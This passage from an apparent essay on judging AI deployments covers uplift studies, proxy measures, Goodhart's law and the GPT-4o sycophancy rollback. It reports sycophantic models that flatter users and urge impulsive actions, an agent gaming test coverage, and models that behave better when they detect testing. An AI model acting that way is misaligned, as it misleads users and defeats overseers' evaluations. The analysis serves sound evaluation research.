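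METR thinks the true gains were probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason, and one never finished any of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI would have helped most. Lowering the pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made this worse. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. The measure METR had fixed in advance in early 2025 was becoming hard to apply within a year.

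Other methods point to bigger gains but rely more on judgement. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically reported that AI had made them three times as fast and raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest value estimates of any group. In a separate analysis of seven staff members' sessions with a coding agent, METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times as long, and the author treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain.

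METR's most recent experiment avoids the problem of recruiting people to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave every participant the same job, speeding up a program that trains an AI model, and randomly assigned each one to one of two Anthropic models. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This measures progress between models, but not how much either one adds to an unaided person's work.

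AI has become more useful for this kind of work since early 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, though its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. It tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration.

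The 2025 trial still matters to the question of timing because it tested people's judgement as well as the tools. In May 2026, METR knew of no other study that had compared survey answers with an experiment on the same people and the same measure. Users of today's tools may well be right that they work faster, but their impressions are weak evidence of how much faster, and would be weaker still for outcomes users never see, such as whether a claimant filed a form a month later.

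### What researchers would fix in advance

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out what to decide before a trial that gives some people access to AI and withholds it from others. Researchers should complete a timestamped preregistration before they collect data. The preregistration should name the subgroups they intend to examine, such as people with more or less experience of AI, and separate analyses that test a claim from exploratory ones. Researchers should also hold the model version constant. An office that buys its assistant from a supplier may not be able to do this, but it can log the date of each version change.

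The guidelines recommend stronger statistical evidence than usual before anyone announces a new effect. The probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme should be below 0.5%, instead of the usual 5%. With 20 independent measures, this would cut the office's chance of a false success from 64% to about 10%, but it would require a larger sample or increase the risk of missing a real improvement.

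Nobody has yet tested whether following these guidelines improves studies. They also cover only randomised trials of how AI affects people, which few deployers run. The part that applies most widely may be a template for stating a result, with fields for the people and tasks concerned, the size of the change, the comparison and the period. The benefits office could fill in everything except the size of the change before launch. If its managers couldn't say what the comparison was, they would still have time to choose one.

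### Criteria that people discover by looking

The case against setting criteria before deployment starts from the experience of people who try to write them. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes EvalGen, a tool that helps developers check a language model's output. A second model suggests criteria, such as a length limit or a certain tone, and the tool generates several automatic checks for each one. Meanwhile, the developer grades a sample of outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those grades.

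Nine practitioners who used language models in their products tried the tool on a task that Shankar and colleagues had adapted from a real application. They could accept suggested criteria, write their own or start by grading. They needed criteria to grade outputs, but they also worked out their criteria by grading. Even those who graded first kept refining their criteria as they saw more outputs, and some changed earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift* and conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before people have judged some outputs.

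The study is small, and the participants were working on a task that was not their own. But the same thing could easily happen in the benefits office. A caseworker who had to define a good reply before launch would probably list accuracy, courtesy and a link to the rules. The discouraging replies have all three. She would have to read several of them before she thought to add that a reply should tell people when they may be entitled to support.

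Criteria drift weakens premise 3, because nobody had the standard needed to catch the fault until someone had seen it. Drift matters less for outcome criteria. Shankar and colleagues studied how people judge individual outputs, whereas the office could specify an outcome criterion, such as the share of entitled people who file a claim, without reading any replies. The outputs that lead people to revise their criteria also don't have to come from a deployment. The office could run last year's phone enquiries through the assistant and have caseworkers debate the replies before any claimant relies on one. This test would still miss problems caused by things real users do that last year's callers didn't.

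A broader objection is that some deployments have no particular outcome to specify. If the office gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant, one may draft letters with it, another may check spreadsheets and a third may find a use that nobody predicted. An exploratory pilot is meant to discover such uses. Under a criterion based on the old tasks, the new ones would count as worthless or as a distraction. The UK's National Audit Office has itself cautioned against judging innovation too narrowly.

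METR's second experiment supports this objection, because some programmers said that AI had changed which kinds of task they attempted. But the new tasks are not always valuable. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for jobs that people take on only because AI has made them easy, and its survey report gives the example of a researcher who builds an interactive display of data that isn't very important to the project. An organisation that lets staff discover the purpose as they go needs some way other than enthusiasm to tell a valuable discovery from a Cadillac task.

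Critics of preregistration doubt that it improves thinking. Szollosi and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, argue that a statistical test is only as informative as the link between the statistical model and the theory it is supposed to test, so declaring the analysis in advance does not strengthen a weak link. They also see little reason to expect preregistration to lead researchers to better theories.

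This objection applies with some force to the benefits office. Suppose that before launch it had written, "At least 80% of conversations should end without a handover to staff." The assistant would have met that threshold while entitled people gave up. A sound experiment on a badly chosen measure gives, in the words of the 2026 guidelines, "a credible answer to the wrong question". Fixing the measure early prevents people from choosing a flattering one later, but not from choosing a bad one at the start. It can even do harm if managers feel bound to a measure that the caseworkers already know is useless.

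### Before the launch or before the data

Most of these objections are to criteria that nobody may revise, and medical researchers don't insist on fixed criteria. Goldacre and colleagues counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the researchers had openly declared the change, because there are often good reasons to change an outcome. They also added two outcomes at the end of their own project and said that these were not in the original protocol. Readers who can see what changed, when and why can judge whether the change looks convenient for whoever made it.

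The benefits office could likewise start with a provisional criterion and explore for the first three months, dating each revision and recording whether the person proposing it had already seen the results. At the end of the third month, on a date set before launch, it would choose its measure and threshold, then judge the assistant only on conversations from the following three months. Choosing the criterion before collecting the data that will decide the verdict removes most of the advantage of choosing late, although the criterion is not strictly prior because the office has already seen earlier results.

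If the assistant changes nothing, the office has a 64% chance of finding an apparent success among its 20 measures during the exploratory months, as calculated earlier. It must then pick one such measure and test it on new conversations, where the chance of another accidental success is 5%. The probability of a false success at both stages is 0.64 × 0.05, or about 3%.

One drawback of this arrangement is that the two periods may be hard to compare, because the supplier may update the model between them and claims may vary with the season. Without a firm end date, the office can also keep exploring for as long as the results are disappointing. The most serious drawback is that claimants are using the assistant while the office is still deciding what counts as success.

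Premise 3 is therefore wrong that the criterion must be finished at launch. An organisation can choose its measure later and still detect a purpose divergence, but only if certain things were in place from the start.

A later assessment needs a baseline, or the means to reconstruct one. An office that handles claims might recover its old rate of complete claims from its case files years later. Other comparisons can be lost. By late 2025, many programmers in METR's research were unwilling to work without AI even for pay, and one likened doing so to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Once an organisation has retrained its staff and closed its phone lines, it cannot easily find out how people would have fared under the old arrangements.

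Evaluating a deployment after the fact also requires records. Chen and Stratton could study 718 firms this way because an analytics company had kept 300 million entries on code, tasks and meetings, and the firms had adopted AI at different times, which provided a comparison. Their method did not require the firms to have defined success when they bought the tools. If the benefits office deleted its chats after 30 days, nobody could match them to case files later, however good the criterion.

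The office has to name some harms before launch, because checking for them cannot wait until exploration ends. The heart trials show why it should name them separately from its main goal. In two of the 25 registered trials, the treatment made no significant difference to the primary outcome, but significantly more of the patients who received it died. Researchers could see this because all 25 trials reported deaths from all causes, whereas about a fifth of the earlier trials did not. The equivalent harm for the benefits office is that entitled people lose money the office cannot pay back. Its managers disagree about queues and phone hours, but they could all agree to check for that loss from the first week and to suspend the assistant if they found it.

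The office can wait to choose its main measure and decide which uses are worth keeping. Setting a threshold late needs more care, because a manager who already knows that 88% of closed conversations ended with a correct answer will find it hard to say honestly whether the minimum should have been 85% or 90%. The office could ask experienced caseworkers elsewhere to suggest a minimum before showing them the figure.

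## How a convenient measure takes the place of an unstated purpose

The benefits office can put off choosing its main measure, but the supplier's dashboard shows figures from the first day. Premise 4 is that whatever an organisation measures in place of an outcome will not reveal the departure from intent. A dashboard figure may do further harm, because people can start working towards it.

### From a dashboard figure to a goal

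Nobody in the office has said what the assistant should achieve, but the supplier already tracks the share of conversations that close without a human stepping in. The head of the office needs a figure for her monthly report to the board, so she includes that one. After a few months of seeing 82%, the board asks for 85% next year. The supplier rewrites the assistant's instructions so that it hands fewer people over to staff, and caseworkers learn that taking over a chat lowers the month's figure. By the end of the second year, the head tells a visiting minister that the assistant exists to resolve enquiries without staff, and new employees have never heard of any other purpose for it.

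Everyone in this example acts sensibly, and nobody decides that closing conversations matters more than getting people their money. The assistant is improving by the only standard still in use. An office that had defined success by outcomes could drift the same way, but someone reading the first monthly report could object that it leaves out the figure they had agreed to watch.

According to Liu and colleagues, most public decision systems rest on models that developers benchmark for predictive accuracy, with no mechanism that holds anyone accountable for beneficial outcomes. Many jurisdictions lack the data and staff to build their own system, so they buy one from a vendor, whose performance figures may come from a different population. An observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts suggested that it had little or no effect on students' success.

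A convenient measure can mislead because it never had much to do with the purpose, because it comes from records kept for another reason, or because it tracked the purpose well until people began trying to raise it.

### Measures that never matched

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity in the 1950s for tests of things like depression, which nobody can observe directly. A valid measure should agree with other measures of the same construct (*convergent validity*) and cover all of the construct's important parts (*content validity*). It also should not measure a different construct instead (*discriminant validity*). A depression questionnaire that mostly measures anxiety lacks discriminant validity, and a doctor who relies on it may prescribe the wrong treatment.

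The office's closure rate does badly on all three. It may not match an audit of correct answers, it covers at most one part of service, and it doesn't distinguish people who gave up from people who got help.

The usual check on an algorithm compares its predictions with recorded outcomes, so it misses this fault if the recorded outcome is the wrong one. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) gives the example of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which wanted to find fraudulent benefit claims. Fraud depends on what the claimant intended, which is hard to establish, so the department used a simpler outcome, whether the claim contained an inaccuracy. That outcome combines deliberate fraud with honest mistakes, so even an algorithm that predicted it perfectly would flag people who had misread the form. Independent investigations later found that the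 algorithm's errors fell unevenly across groups, including by age and disability.

### Health cost as a stand-in for health need

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose the patients. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one widely used algorithm's scores for patients of a large academic hospital, along with the patients' medical records and insurance claims.

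The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. Each year the software gave every patient a risk score based on the previous year's claims. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues compared how ill Black and White patients with the same score were and how much their care went on to cost.

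The algorithm looked fair when judged by patients' costs, but not when judged by their health. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney failure than White patients with the same score.

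This happened because the manufacturer had trained the software to predict total medical spending. The software did not use race, but among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. To explain the difference, Obermeyer and colleagues point to research on barriers such as transport, competing demands from work, and distrust of the health system. An accurate forecast of spending therefore underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

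To see how much the choice of outcome mattered, the researchers trained new models in the same way on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. One model predicted total cost and another predicted active chronic conditions. Among patients at or above the 97th percentile, 14.1% were Black under the cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions model. Each of these models also predicted the other's outcome reasonably well. The top group accounted for 16.5% of all spending under the cost model and 12.1% under the chronic-conditions model.

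A separate simulation used the original algorithm's scores and swapped healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Doctors who could override the scores corrected very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score, 26.9%. The doctors had access to each patient's record, but nobody had shown them the pattern across thousands of patients.

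NIHCM's *Research Insights* reports that the researchers afterwards offered health organisations free help with removing bias from their algorithms. Later work suggests that a small sample can be enough for the check. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a tool that used a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, to identify cost as the biased outcome.

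The case supports premise 4. The algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, yet the Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Nobody could have found the fault by studying those results more closely. But the case is not a pure example of an unstated purpose, because the purpose was on record and the industry had an agreed measure of success, although it was the wrong one. Cost was also part of the programmes' purpose, and Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice to predict cost reasonable for that reason.

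The way the fault was discovered counts against premise 3 and the universal version of the claim. The researchers had no criterion from before the deployment. They chose a better measure years into its use, found it in records the hospital already held, and detected a purpose divergence. The hospital could have made the same comparison, but it took outside researchers to do so, which fits the practical version of the claim.

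### Testing whether an algorithm predicts the wrong thing

Coston proposes a statistical test for faults of this kind, preferably run before launch. The tester lists one or more *permissible proxies* (outcomes that can reasonably stand in for the target) and an *impermissible proxy* (something the algorithm should not be predicting). The tester then checks whether the algorithm predicts the permissible proxies better than the impermissible one.

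First the tester takes a set of held-out cases and refits the algorithm's scores to each outcome separately, so that a score becomes a probability of, say, passing an exam or being a woman. On fresh cases, the tester then calculates the *loss* for each outcome, a penalty that grows as the prediction gets further from what happened. With one permissible outcome, the quantity of interest is

Δ = loss on the impermissible outcome − loss on the permissible outcome.

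The starting assumption is that Δ averages zero or less, meaning that the algorithm predicts the wrong thing at least as well as the right one. The algorithm passes if the data contradict this assumption strongly enough. When several outcomes are permissible, the tester ranks the losses within each case and checks whether the impermissible outcome tends to rank worst. Failing to pass is inconclusive because the sample may have been too small.

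With this kind of comparison, evaluators don't have to decide how accurately an algorithm can predict race before the accuracy is alarming. They should expect some ability to predict race wherever race and the intended outcome are correlated.

Coston tried the test on data about law students, with a model that used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which ranked as the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7% of people. It did not pass for race, which ranked as the best-predicted outcome for 91%. A second model, trained to remove information about race, did not pass either.

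The race result needs careful interpretation because 93% of the people in the data were White. After refitting, even a score made of random numbers would give everyone a 93% chance of being White, with an average loss of about 0.25 on the usual logarithmic scale. For an outcome that splits people evenly, such as above-median grades, the same score would give a loss of 0.69. Race would look better predicted than grades, although the score contains no information about either. Refitting is meant to stop such differences from distorting the comparison, but it does not remove them.

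A measure that does not depend on how common an outcome is gives stronger evidence that the first model carried more information about race than about grades. This measure is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. For the first model, it was 0.89 for being White, 0.63 for above-median first-year grades and 0.50, no better than chance, for gender.

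Coston also tested COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, on data from Broward County, Florida. The permissible outcome was re-arrest within two years, and the impermissible ones were being under 25 and being Black. The score did not pass for age and narrowly missed passing for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a cut-off of 0.025. Coston treats both results as inconclusive and adds that a pass would have proved little about whether re-arrest is a good measure of crime, since many crimes go undetected and police arrest some groups more readily than others.

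She did not run the test on the British fraud algorithm. That would require a sample of claims in which investigators had separated fraud from honest error, with honest error as the impermissible outcome. Although the test needs no threshold, it does need a stated purpose, so someone would first have to say that the department was looking for fraud and not for mistakes.

### Records that somebody kept for another reason

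A figure can be accurate and still be poor evidence for the claim people use it to support. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens with driverless cars. California required companies testing such cars on public roads to report their mileage and their *disengagements*, when the automated system stopped driving or a human took over. The state's motor vehicle department says these reports describe each company's own activity and are not meant for comparisons, though it is tempting to use them to rank companies. A company that tests on quiet suburban streets can expect fewer disengagements than one that tests in city traffic.

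Federal crash reports count crashes but do not record how far the cars drove. A fleet with 20 crashes in 10 million miles has a lower crash rate than a fleet with five crashes in one million, but the second fleet looks safer in a table that lists only crash counts.

The benefits office is in a similar position if its closure count comes from the supplier's billing system. The count may be good for working out what the office owes, but it rises when more people visit the website, and it mixes simple questions about opening hours with questions about irregular earnings. It also leaves out people who looked at the chat window and decided to phone.

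The organisation with the best data often has an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues cite a study that compared Waymo's crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers. The comparison depended on the company's own mileage records, which outsiders could not access. Lin and colleagues would not exclude such studies, but they want the operator to disclose how it collected the data and chose the comparison.

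They recommend that evaluators write an "evaluation contract", which states the claim first and then the evidence that could support it: the outcome, the number of opportunities for failure, the conditions, the source of the records and the comparison. The proposal is conceptual, and nobody has tried it yet. In the office, the claim might be that people with irregular earnings get a correct answer from the assistant as often as they did from staff. Anyone who wrote that down and then opened the billing log would see at once that the log could not support it.

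### What happens when people push on a measure

A sound measure can also become unreliable once people use it to guide decisions. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it for control. People usually quote *Goodhart's law* in a later wording: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The social scientist Donald Campbell noticed the same problem independently and, according to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), before Goodhart. Under *Campbell's law*, the more people use a social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures".

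Neither law explains why the measure fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms of failure, all of which could operate in the benefits office.

*Regressional* failure comes from luck. If the supplier tries hundreds of versions of the assistant's instructions and keeps the one with the best figures, that version is probably good, but luck probably also raised its figures.

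*Extremal* failure occurs when the measure reaches values at which the old relationship no longer holds. A higher closure rate may well mean better answers between 60% and 80%, but to reach 99% the assistant would have to close conversations with people who need a caseworker. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise test coverage and writes tests that run every line of a program without checking its logic. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes this mechanism as especially worrying because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

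*Causal* failure happens when somebody changes the measure without changing what made it informative. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who alters grades, which doesn't improve learning. The office could do the same by removing the button that lets people ask for a human.

*Adversarial* failure requires another party with different goals, such as a supplier that charges for every closed conversation and so gains from ending a difficult one early. In the best-known example, which may be a legend, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people began to breed cobras.

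### How far to trust a very high score

The effect of luck can be calculated. Suppose each version of the assistant's instructions has a true value *G*, and the supplier observes only a score *M*, which is the true value plus an error *E*:

*M* = *G* + *E*.

Let *G* and *E* be independent, and let both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One version scores 4, a result that about one version in 430 would equal or beat. Since *G* and *E* follow the same curve, there is no reason to expect either to have contributed more to the total. Their expected values are therefore equal and add up to 4, so the expected true value is 2. More generally, the expected true value is

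*M* × Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*E*)),

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the error had only a third of the variance of the true value, a version scoring 4 would have an expected true value of 3.

Choosing the highest score is still the best policy here, and anyone who knows the two variances can correct for the exaggeration. But the score is less reliable for ranking the leading versions. Its correlation with the true value is about 0.71 across all versions, but only about 0.27 among those that score above 4. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that this correlation falls towards zero as the cut-off rises. They call this case *benign* because the true value keeps rising.

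The result changes if the error has a heavier tail, meaning that large errors are more common than the bell curve allows. Suppose *E* follows the Cauchy distribution, which also has a single central peak but produces extreme values far more often. A version that scores 4 then has an expected true value of only about 0.57. A version that scores 10 has an expected true value of about 0.2, compared with 5 if errors were normally distributed. Beyond a certain point, a higher score indicates a worse version, because an error of 10 is plausible while a true value near 10 is practically impossible.

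Errors like this are easy to imagine in the office. Most changes to the assistant's instructions would slightly alter the number of conversations closed per hour. A version that ended every chat after one reply would increase that number far more than any of them, whether or not it improved service.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) separate a *weak* form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a *strong* form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the form depends on the tail of the distribution of errors, meaning the gaps between the measure and the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi extend the analysis to errors that depend on the true value. In one of their examples, the largest errors tend to occur where the true value is low, so selecting ever higher scores drives the true value down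 to its minimum. Nobody knows how common heavy-tailed errors are in real deployments, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for research on this.

### Why an outcome left out of the target can keep falling

So far the score has included the true value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens to something the target leaves out. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and wants more of each. A machine pursues an objective that includes only *J* of them, where *J* is smaller than *L*. Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The machine raises its objective as far as resources permit, and nobody changes the objective.

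If the machine settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and get a better score, so it would not have settled yet.

The size of the person's loss depends on the floors. The main theorem shows that the loss can exceed any limit if two conditions hold. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility *u*, the set of feasible states worth at least *u* is closed and bounded.) The second is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor. The result then holds for any choice of attributes in the objective and any method of optimisation.

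Some invented numbers show why. Let *x* be the change in speed since the assistant's launch and *y* the change in help for people entitled to it. Suppose each unit of speed gained takes away at least one unit of help, so that *x* + *y* ≤ 0. The managers value a unit gained at 1 and a unit lost at −2. If the target mentions only speed, raising *x* to 10 lowers *y* to −10, for a total of 10 − 20 = −10. Raising *x* to 100 gives −100. If *y* cannot fall below −3, *x* can rise only to 3, for a total of 3 − 6 = −3.

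An outcome that nobody has defined is an attribute of this kind, because no target can include it. Entitled people can lose out even if the assistant never works against them, because explaining a complicated case takes effort that could have gone into closing two simple ones. In the office, the share of entitled people who claim cannot fall below zero, so the theorem predicts a slide towards the lowest share the assistant can bring about, rather than unlimited loss. The debts and evictions that follow from missed payments can get much worse before they reach a limit.

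The theorem describes the eventual result of relentless optimisation, and a supplier who adjusts the instructions a few times a year may never get near it. Until resources run short, speed and help can improve together. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a system that recommends content produces gains at first and losses later. Good results in the first months are therefore weak evidence that it is safe to keep optimising for a target.

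Writing criteria down does not solve the problem either, since a list of two outcomes leaves all others unprotected. Even an objective that includes the true goal can fail if it slightly rewards an intermediate step. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for a simple case in which reaching the true goal earns a reward of *M*, and the objective mistakenly gives *M*/20 for every moment spent at an intermediate stage. If each trip to the goal takes a hundred moments, pursuing it earns roughly *M*/100 per moment, so the machine earns more by staying at the intermediate stage indefinitely. An office that gave its assistant credit for closed conversations as well as for completed claims would run this risk.

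Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The machine could leave every omitted attribute unchanged, but this is hard to arrange when nobody has a list of those attributes. Or the person could revise the objective regularly. They prove that each small step then makes the person better off, provided that the machine wastes no resources and the objective always covers the attributes that matter most at that moment. The machine must also change the world slowly enough for the person to react, and the person must be able to see the whole world, including the attributes missing from the objective. The office could revise its target every quarter, but managers who looked only at the dashboard would not learn that entitled people were giving up, and so would have no reason to add them to the target.

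## Engagement and user approval as measures of success

The companies behind chatbots and social networks rely heavily on two kinds of measure. *Engagement* is what people do with a product, including how long they stay, what they click on or share, and whether they come back. *Approval* is how they rate it, by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button or by choosing the better of two replies. Companies often compare versions in an *A/B test*, which gives a random group of users the new version while the others keep the old one.

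Engagement is supposed to show that people value what they get. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, call this relying on *revealed preferences*. The ranking system treats engagement with a post as a sign that the person wanted to see it. In April 2023 Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a post and lingering on it for at least two minutes. User approval is supposed to show that an AI's reply was good, or that it helped.

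Engagement and user approval can both be misleading. A claimant who opens the benefits office's assistant three times in a week adds to the number of return visits whether she finds it useful or is still waiting for an answer. Approval depends on what users can judge at the time, and the claimants who thanked the assistant had no way to judge its discouraging replies.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

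On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. By 28 April it was withdrawing the update. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their own interests. Besides flattery, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" among the effects.

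The fault came from the last stage of training, reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

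Some invented numbers show how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are

honest: 0.8 − 0.3*w*,  flattering: 0.6 + 0.3*w*.

Training favours the honest reply as long as *w* is below one third. If *w* starts at 0.2 and two separate changes each add 0.1, either change alone raises *w* only to 0.3, but both together raise it to 0.4, and training begins to favour flattery.

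Before launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of the update, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Expert testers also talked to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, while others were more concerned about its tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' concerns, and it launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

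OpenAI then watched early usage, user feedback and internal signals, and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The case supports premise 4, that substitute measures do not reveal the departure. The A/B test was a poor check regardless of its size, because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had just started training the model on those ratings. A model that learns to win approval will tend to do well on such a test, whatever else it has learned.

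Yet some people noticed the problem before launch, and OpenAI itself noticed it within three days of launch. They did so without a sycophancy score, so the claim does not hold in every case. The programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the expert testers. The testers' feeling that something was slightly off was hard to weigh against favourable test results, and OpenAI had given them no authority to stop a launch on those grounds.

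The fault was probably discovered quickly partly because it was so blatant. A model that flattered people a little more each month might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help where people come to regret advice they liked at the time, but it won't help people who never find out that the advice was bad, such as the claimants who gave up.

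### After sycophancy had a score

OpenAI started measuring sycophancy soon afterwards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, the company scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the then-current GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its successor, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

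OpenAI trained the model on a sycophancy score, so by Goodhart's law a good result on a similar test is weaker evidence than it looks. The results from real traffic, which OpenAI called preliminary, are more reassuring because those conversations were not a fixed test set. These results also show that the GPT-4o model still in use that summer was far more sycophantic than it needed to be, several months after OpenAI had withdrawn the version whose sycophancy was widely noticed.

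OpenAI has since extended its testing to related harms. In October 2025 it reported that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and achieved a 65–80% reduction in replies that fell short of its standards. In June 2026 it announced deployment simulation, which tests an unreleased model on a sample of past conversations with real users. TechNews' *OpenAI「部署模擬」以真實對話模擬實際上線環境，提前找出 AI 風險* (2026) explains that natural conversations make the model less likely to realise it is being tested and so behave better than usual. Deployment simulation resembles the benefits office trying its assistant on last year's phone enquiries.

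OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes mental health tests with simulated users and a check for false statements in cases that users had flagged. The check uses disapproval to choose which cases to examine, which is safer than training a model to avoid disapproval. Complaints can lead evaluators to errors, but cases that draw no complaints may also contain errors.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) shows how much a specific measure can reveal. Researchers sampled a million conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, from March and April 2026, then kept one per user, which left about 639,000. In about 38,000 of these, users asked what they should do about a personal matter, such as a job, an illness or a partner. A Claude model serving as an automatic grader then judged whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged,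 gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly.

The grader found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Typical faults were agreeing that someone's partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, and helping people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. Relationships accounted for 12% of the guidance conversations, so they produced about a third of the sycophantic ones. The overall rate alone would not have shown which subjects had the most sycophancy.

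Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Sycophancy appeared in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. These two rates don't quite fit an overall figure of 9%, which should lie between them. Anthropic used the patterns it found to write artificial relationship scenarios for training. It then gave its new models the beginnings of real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, and graded how the new models continued them. On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved in other domains. Anthropic cautions that many things change between models, so it cannot say how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

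This is detection in the sense that it makes a comparison using a named fault, an observable and a baseline. Anthropic did not publish a rate of sycophancy that it would consider acceptable. Its researchers also could not see what happened after the chats ended. They don't know whether anyone left a partner because of what Claude said, or whether a friend would have given the same advice. The grader measures a quality of the conversation, which is closer to what Anthropic wants than a thumbs-up is, but is still a proxy for the user's welfare.

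### What people click on and what they say they want

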